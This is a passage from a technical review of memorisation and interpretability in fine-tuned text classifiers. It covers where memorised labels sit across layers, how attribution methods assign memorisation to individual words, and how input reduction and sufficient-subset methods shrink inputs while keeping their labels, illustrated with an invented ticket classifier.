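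Memorisation also rose with the learning rate, the size of each training step, in 14 of 15 series of runs. A higher rate could mean more training, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs with the same training loss. Memorisation was still greater at the higher rate, and they say they do not know why. Model size made no consistent difference as long as training stopped at the lowest held-out loss.

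In another set of runs, they kept the applicants' files the same and changed the rule that produced the codes. When the rule was a simple lookup, the model learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the point where a careful developer would stop training. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower the loss only by associating each code with the applicant's name and number. This agrees with the findings on reviews and exam questions, where models memorised what they could not learn from the other examples.

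Rare, hard examples in an otherwise easy dataset were memorised most. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues put 20 examples with random four-digit answers into a training set of 2,000, where the rest were learnable. A model trained on the 20 alone reached its lowest held-out loss after one epoch, because random numbers offer no pattern to generalise from. In the mixture, the other 1,980 examples kept the held-out loss falling for about ten epochs, so the model saw the 20 about ten times. Training on the mixture made the random answers 66 times more probable than training on the 20 alone did in the smallest model, and 15 times more probable in the next smallest. These factors are rough, since three runs that differed only in their random seed gave ratios from 99 to 8,671. The effect disappeared in a similar mixture with larger models, because they learned the easy examples within an epoch or two.

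When a company stops training once held-out loss stops improving, ordinary tickets, such as requests for coffee beans and light bulbs, determine how many times the classifier goes over the few odd complaints. These runs do not show whether a classifier with two labels responds as strongly as a generator, since a label gives the model far less to fit than a four-digit number does.

### Where in the network

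If one layer held the memorised examples, an engineer could inspect it, or reset it. Work on image classifiers had suggested something of the kind, with lower layers learning general features and the last ones memorising. Dankers and Titov tested this on text with the false labels described earlier. Their 12 tasks included word meaning, entailment, sentiment, hate speech and topic, with 2,500 to 16,000 training examples each. The four models, BERT and small versions of OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, all have 12 layers. They looked for the memorised labels in four ways:

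- **Swapping.** They replaced some layers with those of a twin model trained on the correct labels.
- **Retraining.** They reset some layers to their pretrained weights and trained only those layers again, on correctly labelled examples.
- **Gradients.** They calculated which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the false labels.
- **Probing.** They trained a small classifier on each layer's vectors to pick out the falsely labelled texts, and took a jump in its score from one layer to the next as a sign that the layer was involved.

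To check the methods, they first built models in which they knew which layers had learned the false labels. They trained the whole network on one task, but let the task with false labels change only two layers, at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. Swapping and retraining pointed to one of the right layers almost every time. Gradients and probing did so in just over 60% of cases, compared with one in six for a random guess, and for Pythia the gradients were hardly better than guessing. The near-perfect scores overstate how well swapping and retraining work, because both methods act on whole layers and the test also froze whole layers.

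The check also showed that two layers are enough to fit false labels, wherever they are in the network. When all 12 layers could change, memorisation was spread across them. For most combinations of model and task, changing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation that changing all 12 would undo. Dankers and Titov found that fully reversing the memorisation in OPT required changing 7 to 10 layers on two tasks, entailment and the SST-2 film reviews.

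Early layers still mattered more than late ones. To see why, Dankers and Titov averaged the vectors of each of two classes at every layer and measured where the falsely labelled texts lay on the line between the two averages. The texts moved gradually through the layers from their true class towards the class of their false label. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the twin model stopped this drift on every task. Replacing the top six stopped it on only a few, because on the others the texts were already closer to the false class.

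The crossing point came early for entailment and word-meaning tasks and late for topic classification. The better a model did on new examples of a task, the later the layers it used for memorising, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.75 across all models and tasks. This runs against the usual assumption that harder language tasks need higher layers. One possible explanation is that in an easy task the early layers already place a text in its true class, and later layers have to move it out again. A larger OPT model with 24 layers gave a similar ordering of tasks, but its middle layers mattered most and its lowest layers much less.

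Dankers and Titov acknowledge several limits. Texts with flipped labels may not behave like naturally unusual ones, such as sarcastic reviews. Swapping and retraining layers is better for ruling layers out than for showing which ones are essential, and projecting onto the line between two class averages reduces hundreds of dimensions to one. They also studied the falsely labelled texts as a group, so a single text could still depend on a few layers.

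Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training text a random extra label and trained a small output head on each layer to predict it. These labels were used to train only the heads, not the rest of the network, so a head could succeed only if its layer's vectors differed enough between texts to identify each one. In RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Yahoo! Answers for 50 epochs, the heads did best at layer 7 of 12 and worse after that. In an image model, the score rose with depth. The RoBERTa result is compatible with that of Dankers and Titov, whose probes could still pick out falsely labelled texts at the last layer. The last layer needs information about the label, while the details that identify a text can fade once the label is determined.

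Studies of recitation disagree more sharply about which layers are involved. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), some researchers traced memorised passages in text generators to the lower layers, while others reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. Both findings can be true if many layers contribute, since disrupting any one of them can stop the output.

When Zheng and Jiang studied film reviews, they froze DistilBERT's word embeddings and the lower four of its six layers to save computation, so their scores cannot capture whatever those parts would have memorised in ordinary fine-tuning. An engineer repairing the ticket classifier might alter one layer until the model no longer labels the six words "urgent", but Dankers and Titov warn that a changed label does not prove that the rest of the network has stopped storing the example.

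## Which words in a memorised example carry the memorisation?

Memorisation of a training example may involve most of a network's layers but only a few of the example's words. Engineers normally use attribution methods, which divide a model's output among the words of its input, to find out which words drive a prediction. Zheng and Jiang adapted these methods to find out which words of a training example made memorising it necessary.

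### Which words drive a prediction

The simplest method is to delete a word and see how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies it to language models. Suppose the ticket classifier gives "urgent" a probability of 97% for "lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection" and 70% without "stuck". Then "stuck" scores 27 points. The method fails when either of two words is enough for the label. If "lift" and "stuck" are each enough for "urgent", deleting either one changes little, so both score near zero. Deleting one of three copies of a complaint hides the effect of the group in the same way.

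A second method uses gradients. The classifier turns each word into a vector, so an engineer can calculate how steeply the output changes as that vector changes. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, multiply this gradient by the vector and sum over its dimensions. One backward pass scores every word, with positive scores for words that support the prediction and negative scores for words that count against it. However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the vector. With two labels, the slope of the probability is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. A word that took the classifier from 50% to 99% can therefore get a tiny score.

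Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets round this by starting from a baseline $x'$, an input with no information in it, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a few dozen steps approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so if the model's output is 50% for the baseline and 97% for the ticket, the word scores total 47 percentage points.

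Researchers still disagree about how well gradient scores describe a model. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models, found that among methods that use a model's internals, only gradient-based attribution consistently helped to predict the model's behaviour. However, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) cites earlier work in which some attribution maps for images looked much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights.

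### Attributing the memorisation score

For the lift complaint, any of these methods would probably rank "stuck" highest. But the classifier may have learned that word from two hundred other tickets, in which case the word explains the prediction but is unrelated to memorisation.

Zheng and Jiang therefore divide up the example's self-influence score. Their baseline is a text $z'$ of the same length and with the same label as the example $z$, but with a mask token, BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, in place of every word. They then calculate how far the probability of $z$'s label would fall if training moved a little weight from $z$ to $z'$:

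$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{replace}}(z) = -s^{\top}\big(\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z', \hat\theta)\big), \qquad s = H^{-1}\nabla P(y \mid x; \hat\theta)$$

The first term is the example's self-influence. The second term subtracts what a text with no words and the same label would contribute, leaving only the part due to the words.

With $s$ held fixed, each possible input $X$ gives one number, $F(X) = -s^{\top}\nabla L((X, y), \hat\theta)$, and the score is $F(X) - F(X')$. That is exactly the kind of difference that integrated gradients can divide up. Zheng and Jiang follow a straight line from the masked text to the real one in 50 steps, with $F$ in place of the label's probability. This gives one number for each dimension of each word's vector, and summing over the dimensions gives one score for word $t$:

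$$a_t = \sum_{l} (X_{t,l} - X'_{t,l}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(X' + \alpha(X - X'))}{\partial X_{t,l}}\, d\alpha$$

Each step differentiates twice, first with respect to the weights and then with respect to the input. A negative score means that the word made the example easier to fit.

To test the method, they took the tenth of each training set with the highest self-influence, masked the top-scoring words in each example, and calculated how much influence the altered text would have on the original. They report the relative drop in self-influence:

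$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z, z) - \mathcal{I}(z^{\text{masked}}, z)}{\mathcal{I}(z, z)}$$

Masking the top-scoring words produced a much larger drop than masking the same number of random words, and the gap lasted until almost 90% of the words were masked.

This is good evidence that the method divides the estimate correctly, but weaker evidence about memorisation itself, because the same influence formula is used to pick the words and to evaluate the result. A stricter test would mask "Tuesday" and "inspection" in all three lift complaints, retrain, and check whether the group's memorisation score fell from 0.51. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-scoring words and measures how much of the output remains. Zheng and Jiang ran only the removal test, so their result does not show that a short phrase could account for most of a memorisation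 score by itself.

### Why these words

In the negative review that begins with "tremendous promise", the high-scoring words were that phrase and "intriguing and alluring". In most of the top-ranked reviews, the model likewise had to memorise the phrases that pointed away from the label. In Yahoo! Answers, "business" scored highly in a question filed under Health, whose writer was thinking of taking over a women's health business. "Sports" also scored highly in a question filed under Education & Reference, from a parent worried about a son's grades.

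The classifier needs to memorise little of the rest of the review. It learns from other negative reviews that "cliches" is criticism, and from many positive ones that "tremendous promise" is praise. To fit this review, it has to learn an exception for "tremendous promise".

One of Zheng and Jiang's examples does not fit this account. In a question labelled Sports, "football" and "field" got high scores, although they agree with the label. They guess that this is because the phrase "football field" was rare, occurring in only 2 of 1,000 Sports examples in the training set.

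A toy model suggests that the guess is reasonable. Take an invented ticket classifier with one weight $w_j$ per word, which adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability $P$ of "urgent". "Stuck" has a weight of +2. "Inspection" has −1, because most tickets about inspections are routine, and "Tuesday" has 0. A ticket with all three words has a sum of 1, which makes $P$ 73%. Suppose also that the Hessian has no interactions between words, so that its inverse is one number per word, the freedom of that word's weight to move without spoiling the fit to other tickets. This is 1 for "stuck", 2 for "inspection" and 10 for "Tuesday", which hardly any other ticket contains. For this model

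$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = (1-P)\,s_j - P(1-P)\,w_j\,(s \cdot x),$$

where $s_j$ is proportional to the word's freedom. The first term is large for rare words. The second is positive for words whose weight points to the other label, because they raise the loss. Integrating from an empty ticket gives:

| Word | Weight towards "urgent" | Freedom of the weight | Share of the prediction | Share of the memorisation score |
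|---|---|---|---|---|
| stuck | +2 | 1 | +0.46 | −0.49 |
| inspection | −1 | 2 | −0.23 | +0.43 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 10 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Total | | | 0.23 | 0.69 |

"Stuck" contributes most to the prediction but has a negative share of the memorisation score, while "Tuesday" contributes nothing to the prediction and has the largest share. A fine-tuned encoder doesn't have one weight per word, but the effects of rarity and disagreement with the label match what Zheng and Jiang found in DistilBERT.

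So a phrase with a high memorisation score may not make the classifier output the memorised label. The film-review classifier would very likely label "tremendous promise" on its own as "positive", although it memorised those words in a negative review. A method that deletes unimportant words for as long as the label stays the same would probably remove the phrase early.

### Where word scores stop making sense

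Zheng and Jiang left their inference task, SNLI, out of this part of the study because they found the word scores hard to interpret, probably because the label depends on a relation between two sentences. In the pair about the man at the keyboard, the model had to memorise that "keyboard" and "piano" can mean the same thing, and one score per word cannot show that link. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* lists interactions between inputs as one of the questions its method leaves open.

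Han and colleagues had already run into this difficulty. They fine-tuned the top four layers of BERT on 10,000 film reviews and, separately, on 10,000 sentence pairs. For each of a few dozen new texts, they scored the words by gradient and the training examples by influence function, then checked whether the two kinds of explanation agreed. In one check, they deleted a word from the new text and counted how many of the text's ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten. For reviews, 84% stayed when the word was of middling importance and 65% when it was the word that most supported the prediction, as one would expect if both methods describe the same model. For sentence pairs, the fewest stayed (33%) when they deleted the word that counted most against the prediction.

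The influential training examples were more informative than the individual words. For a test pair about a manager and a secretary, the influential examples were mostly pairs whose two sentences shared the same words, whatever the subject. That suggests BERT relied on the overlap, which is a property of the pair rather than of any single word. Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it.

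They also checked the influence scores by retraining. Removing the most supportive 10% of the training reviews lowered the model's confidence by 6.0%, compared with 1.7% for a random 10%. The gap was wider for sentence pairs, where removing the most supportive 10% lowered confidence by 11.6% and removing a random 10% raised it by 0.1%. These tests removed a thousand examples at once, which is a much coarser change than removing a single one, such as one tenant's complaint.

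### Linking a new text to words in the training data

The engineer's six words are not a training example, so self-influence doesn't apply to them directly. Several methods combine the two steps to find which words in which training examples affected the prediction on a new text.

In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) trace the most important word in a new text back to words in the training examples. They take the word's gradient score, use influence functions to find the training examples that raised it, and then replace each word of those examples with an "unknown" token to see which ones mattered. One test review says that the best way to enjoy a film is to lower one's expectations. The model labelled it wrongly and relied on "best", which the method traced to training reviews containing "the best in recent memory" and "another best of the year selection".

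Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, measured whether such combinations help to find dataset cues. They trained BERT on 5,000 film reviews, some of which contained a rating such as "8/10", and confirmed that the model used the ratings: changing them to the opposite extreme flipped 38% of the predictions on reviews that had one. For each of 100 test reviews, they then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words:

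- Integrated gradients on the test review alone found one in 78% of cases.
- A ranking of influential training examples, with every word in them counted equally, found none.
- Six combinations of the two approaches found one in 48% to 99% of cases.

The best combinations of influential examples and word scores beat word scores alone, but a poor combination did worse. In a small user study, nine graduate students tried to identify cues that the researchers had planted in reviews. They succeeded 4% of the time with influential examples alone, 32% with word scores on the test review alone, and 47% with both.

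These results concern dataset cues, which are easier to find than one memorised ticket because hundreds of examples show the same pattern. The procedure also needs a validation set where the cue causes mistakes, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest limitation. An engineer who does not already suspect the lift complaint would not have such a set.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) adapts TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training, so that the score splits by word without any extra integration. The adapted version uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the table that assigns each word its first vector. A word's entry gets a gradient only if the word occurs in the text, so the influence of one text on another is a sum over the words they share. The same training text can affect different inputs through different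 words. In one of the paper's examples, a training comment labelled "non-toxic" contains both "lazy" and "end". Its influence on one toxic test comment is −9.2, of which "lazy" accounts for −7.6. Its influence on another is −3.45, of which "end" accounts for −3.12.

Unlike Zheng and Jiang, they tested their method by retraining. They fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 comments, removed the 10 to 100 training comments that most supported a given prediction, and retrained ten times for each setting. The model's score for the correct label fell by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 when they picked the comments using TracIn on the last layer. Removing comments picked by a cruder method that mostly measures word overlap lowered the score by 0.067, so a good part of the gain comes from finding texts that share distinctive words.

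They attribute the last layer's poor performance to its gradients, which look alike for many different texts and largely cancel out. This calls for some caution about Zheng and Jiang's word scores, which come from the top two layers and the classification head. The embedding method also has a drawback for studying memorisation. When it compares a training example with itself, each word's score is the squared length of its own gradient. That score is never negative, so it cannot separate words that made the example harder to fit from words that made it easier.

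### Newer work

Recent successors mostly deal with images or text generators. Bacha and George applied joint attribution to image classifiers. In an insertion test, they kept the 20% of a training image's pixels with the highest scores, blanked the rest, and trained for one more step on that image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078, whereas with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. They also added a red square to the training photographs of sheep in a sheep-or-cow task. The model then mistook a sheep without a square for a cow, and a standard attribution method applied to that photograph highlighted the sheep. Only the joint method, applied to the training photographs, highlighted the square. A text classifier could likewise misclassify a ticket because of a word the ticket doesn't contain.

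For text generators, the software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) divides a training text's influence among its tokens for three attribution methods. It can do this because each layer's gradient is a sum over token positions. The same is true of an encoder with a classification head, so the calculation should also work for the ticket classifier. In the higher layers, though, the vector at the position of "stuck" already contains information from the words around it.

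Influence functions give low scores to training examples that the model fits closely, and a score of zero when the fit is perfect. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) addresses this by changing the training labels to uninformative ones, moving them back to the true labels in a few steps, and adding up each example's influence along the way. Low scores matter less for attribution within a single text. In a classifier with two labels, a close fit shrinks $s$, which multiplies every word's score, so the words' ranking stays the same. But the low score may keep the example from reaching the top of the list that the engineer inspects.

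These findings may not carry over well to larger models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on data selected with influence functions. On two of three tasks, these models did worse than models trained on examples chosen by a simple similarity measure.

### What an investigator needs

Anyone who can send texts to the classifier and see its label probabilities can use word deletion. Gradient scores require the classifier's weights. Memorisation attribution also requires the training example, its label, and enough of the training data to estimate the Hessian. TracIn requires checkpoints saved during training. Joint attribution must score every training example for each new text, which took Han and colleagues about ten minutes per text for 10,000 examples on one graphics card, with two thirds of BERT's layers frozen.

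The company that trained the ticket classifier has all of this if it kept the tickets. A customer who bought only the finished model could find out that "stuck" drives the prediction, but would need the text of the lift complaint to learn whether "Tuesday" contributed to its memorisation.

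## What is left when an input is cut to the shortest phrase that keeps its label?

Word scores rank every word of a ticket, but an engineer may want something simpler, such as a short phrase that gets the same label on its own. One way to find such a phrase is to remove a few words at a time and check the label after each cut. Researchers published the two standard algorithms for this in 2018 and 2019 and tested them mostly on older recurrent and convolutional networks. Later work on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, has confirmed some of the results and complicated others.

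### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) give each word a deletion score, which is how far the probability $f(y \mid x)$ of the model's predicted label $y$ falls when that word is removed. Input reduction deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the rest, and repeats for as long as the predicted label stays the same. It never uses the true label. Exact scoring takes one run of the model per word, so they used the gradient score instead, and they report that it chose the same words for deletion.

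Always deleting the least important word can miss a shorter result. They therefore added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and can delete any of the five least important words at each step, with fewer choices as the text gets short.

The experiments covered finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), judging how two sentences relate (SNLI), and answering questions about images (VQA). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. One SQuAD paragraph states that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model answered "Stanford University" at every step below. The two numbers at each step are its confidence in where the answer starts and ends.

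| Question | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

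The first word removed was "Broncos", the only one that identifies the team. The model's confidence was slightly higher on "Where did practice the Super ?" than on the full question.

Beam search reduced inputs to an average of 1.50 words on SNLI, 2.27 on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA. Feng and colleagues tested whether people could still answer from the reduced inputs. They took 200 examples per task that the model had got right, and showed the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The model's answers were the same for both versions because words were removed only if its answer did not change. The last column is for models retrained with the remedy described below.

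| Human accuracy (%) | Full input | Reduced input | Reduced input after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

When workers chose between a reduced input and a random selection of the same number of words, they picked the reduced input only about half the time.

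The reduced SNLI inputs seem to keep some information about the label, so Feng and colleagues probably go a little too far in concluding that reduced inputs lack the information to support any label. If people could learn nothing about the label from the fragments, their accuracies for the three labels would add up to about 100%, whatever they guessed. The accuracies add up to 141%, compared with 208% for the full sentences.

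### Confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Feng and colleagues attribute these results mainly to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the model's predictions for real training texts, so it does not penalise high confidence on "did practice Super ?". Neural networks are often very confident about such inputs.

Overfitting does not seem to be the cause. Input reduction gave similar results on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each epoch, including early ones. A second network with a different design also gave the same answer on reduced SNLI inputs 81.3% of the time, so the reduced inputs are probably not accidents of one model's weights.

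The importance scores of words also change as the input is reduced. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third, after one unimportant word was deleted. Ranking the words once, on the full input, is therefore a poor way to predict which ones will remain.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models to be unsure about reduced inputs. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the results as $\tilde{\mathcal X}$, and continued training to maximise

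$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x \in \tilde{\mathcal X}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(y \mid \tilde x)\big).$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. The small constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Adding this term is called entropy regularisation.

The remedy hardly changed accuracy on ordinary examples (85.71% before and 85.72% after on SNLI, 77.41% and 78.03% on SQuAD). The average length of reduced inputs grew from 1.50 to 2.20 words on SNLI, from 2.27 to 4.97 on SQuAD, and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" shrank to "did" before the remedy and to "spend Astor money on ?" afterwards. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. People's accuracy on the reduced inputs rose a lot on SQuAD but only a little on SNLI, where two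 words still give a reader little information.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, ask for more than an unchanged label. They choose a threshold $\tau$, such as a probability of 0.9, and look for a minimal set of words $S$ with $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ is the text with every word outside $S$ masked. For the ticket classifier, the algorithm would run as follows:

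1. Mask each word of the ticket in turn, and keep masked the one whose loss leaves the probability of "urgent" highest. Repeat until every word is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches $\tau$. The restored words are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the rest of the ticket in the same way. Stop when the remaining words together no longer reach $\tau$.

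The algorithm masks every word before it builds the subset, because the probability can drop below the threshold and rise again as more words are masked. A search that stopped at the first drop could return far too many words.

Step 3 produces subsets that share no words. This helps when a ticket contains more than one reason for its label, which is the case where deletion scores fail. Carter and colleagues show that for a model built like a logical "or", their algorithm returns each sufficient group separately.

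They prove two propositions. The first is that masking any one further word of a subset lowers the probability below the threshold, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one the search found. The second is that masking all the subsets together also lowers the probability below the threshold, unless they cover the whole text.

Neither proposition rules out a smaller subset that the search never tried. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal explanations from cardinality-minimal ones, which are the smallest possible. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding the smallest subset is NP-complete for a common type of neural network when a fixed mask replaces the other words. Roughly, no known algorithm finds the smallest subset efficiently for all long inputs. They also show that even a good approximation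 is hard to find.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, using a recurrent network trained on 70,000 reviews to predict the aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a prediction of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and one of at most 0.45 as strongly negative. The median subset contained 3.9% of the review's words, and the longest contained 17.3%. When they instead ranked words by integrated gradients and added them until the prediction reached the threshold, the median was 7.7% and the longest was 89.7%.

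Most of the published subsets make sense. Positive ones include "creme brulee brulee" and "smell amazing wonderful", and negative ones include "rancid horrid" and "vomit". A convolutional network with about the same accuracy relied more on general praise, such as "delicious" and "very nice", which could equally be about taste. A subset that was enough for one network to keep the label was usually not enough for the other, so a key phrase depends on the particular trained model as well as the text.

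### Overinterpretation

Later work on photographs, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), found subsets of the images that made no sense to people. The paper defines overinterpretation as what happens when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an input that mean nothing to people.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that backward selection masked last. A ResNet20, a small image network, classified these remnants as accurately as the full images (92.5% for both), but it was only 10% accurate on a random 5% of pixels, no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify the selected remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy.

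Overconfidence alone could produce this result, so they trained new networks only on the remnants. These reached 92.5% accuracy on the remnants of test images, compared with 50% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. They conclude that the remnants contain real patterns from the dataset, which a network can learn and use on new images. This conclusion calls for some caution because a trained network's own prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may have revealed the class. The new networks' accuracy also almost exactly matches that of the network that chose the pixels.

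Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger and raised accuracy. Randomly blanking 20% of the pixels in training and testing also made the subsets larger. It lowered the ResNet20's accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary images but raised it by 6 points on corrupted ones.

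### Transformer classifiers

Fine-tuned encoders also often keep their labels after heavy cuts. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) deleted the least important half of the tokens from each text. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still gave the same label for 82.5% of film reviews (50% by guessing) and 69.4% of the sentence pairs in MNLI (33% by guessing), a dataset similar to SNLI that covers more genres of text. Crowd workers judged 86% of the shortened texts incomprehensible. RoBERTa was 99.96% sure that "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" was negative, and equally sure when only "a–n won do to franchise" remained.

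They also tested entropy regularisation on RoBERTa, with several kinds of scrambled input. The model kept its label on such inputs only 35% of the time on average, but its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by more than a point on some tasks, a drop that Feng and colleagues had not seen. Three standard methods of calibration, which bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, made almost no difference to how often the model kept its label.

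The remaining words sometimes still make sense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment towards a particular target in a sentence, and most of the reduced examples it discusses could be interpreted meaningfully. The paper based this on its own reading of selected examples, not on a test with crowd workers.

The amount of text that can be cut without changing the label varies between encoders. In *Robust Infidelity* (2023), a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments changed its label only after an average of 69.6% of the tokens were masked, and a RoBERTa classifier only after an average of 88.2%.

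When Bassan and colleagues ran the sufficient-subset algorithm on BERT, the subsets averaged 22.6% of the words in long film reviews and 12.7% in SNLI. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 3.9% for beer reviews, because the texts and tasks differ.

They also trained BERT to mark a sufficient subset of its own input as a second output, adding one loss term for keeping the label and another for using few words. When mask tokens replaced the other words, the marked words kept the label in 98% of film reviews and 96% of SNLI pairs. Accuracy fell by less than one point. The subsets were larger, at 29% of the words in film reviews and 39% in SNLI pairs.

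The newest results concern large language models used as classifiers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI. A larger RoBERTa kept 24% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The gap was smaller for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

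Much of what is left on MNLI seems to be dataset cues in small words, such as "not" and "never" in sentences labelled as contradictions. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new sentence pairs. Two language models that they did not test wrote the second sentence of most pairs. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models they tested kept more of their accuracy on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its cues. When they left only nouns and verbs, the seven models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs written to avoid the cues.

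Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, masked 80% of the text for tasks that included spotting duplicate bug reports, and BERT kept more than 90% of its performance. But they had trained it on masked text, so the result shows that a model can learn from the remaining fragments, not that a classifier trained on full text would keep its labels. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies greedy deletion to the written reasoning of text generators. On average, it could remove 46% of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases.

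### Deletion, masks and thresholds

An engineer who cuts down the lift complaint has to decide how to remove words. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) lists three options, which are deleting a token, blocking the network's attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token. Deletion puts words side by side that were not adjacent in the original, as in "did practice Super". Masking keeps the remaining words in position but surrounds them with placeholders, whereas BERT's pretraining hid only 15% of the tokens at a time. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found that masked inputs were consistently close to RoBERTa's training data only if fine-tuning had included masked texts.

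Carter and colleagues used the average of all word vectors as their mask because it changed the beer-review network's predictions least. Substituting a word drawn at random from the corpus had a similar effect, while deletion, a vector of zeros and the padding token all changed the predictions more.

Whether a phrase counts as sufficient can depend on what replaces the deleted words. Bassan and colleagues applied Anchors, another method for finding short sufficient phrases, to a BERT classifier of film reviews. The phrases averaged 1.1% of the review and kept the label 89% of the time when random words replaced the rest, but only 40% of the time when mask tokens did.

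Some inputs also keep their label because the network can predict the missing words. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022) found that RoBERTa could still predict some missing nouns and verbs after all the others were removed, which may partly explain its high scores on shortened text.

The phrase that remains can also depend on the threshold. The invented classifier that adds up word weights gives +2 to "stuck", −1 to "inspection", +1.5 to "lift" and 0 to the rest, so the six words together have a 92% probability of being "urgent". Input reduction deletes "inspection" first, which raises the probability to 97%, and ends with "stuck" alone, at 88%. The sufficient subset is also "stuck" at a threshold of 0.85, but "lift stuck" at 0.9. At 0.95 the sufficient-subset algorithm returns nothing because the full phrase does not reach the threshold, although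 "lift stuck" alone would. Neither method keeps "Tuesday", however much it contributed to memorisation.

A classifier must also give some label to an empty ticket. If that label is "routine", input reduction can reduce almost any routine ticket to a meaningless word. Carter and colleagues' algorithm returns no subset when the fully masked text reaches the threshold. Language models can have a strong default too. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of the MNLI pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. It appeared to keep 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for this preference. The engineer should therefore check how the classifier labels a blank ticket before interpreting a reduced one.

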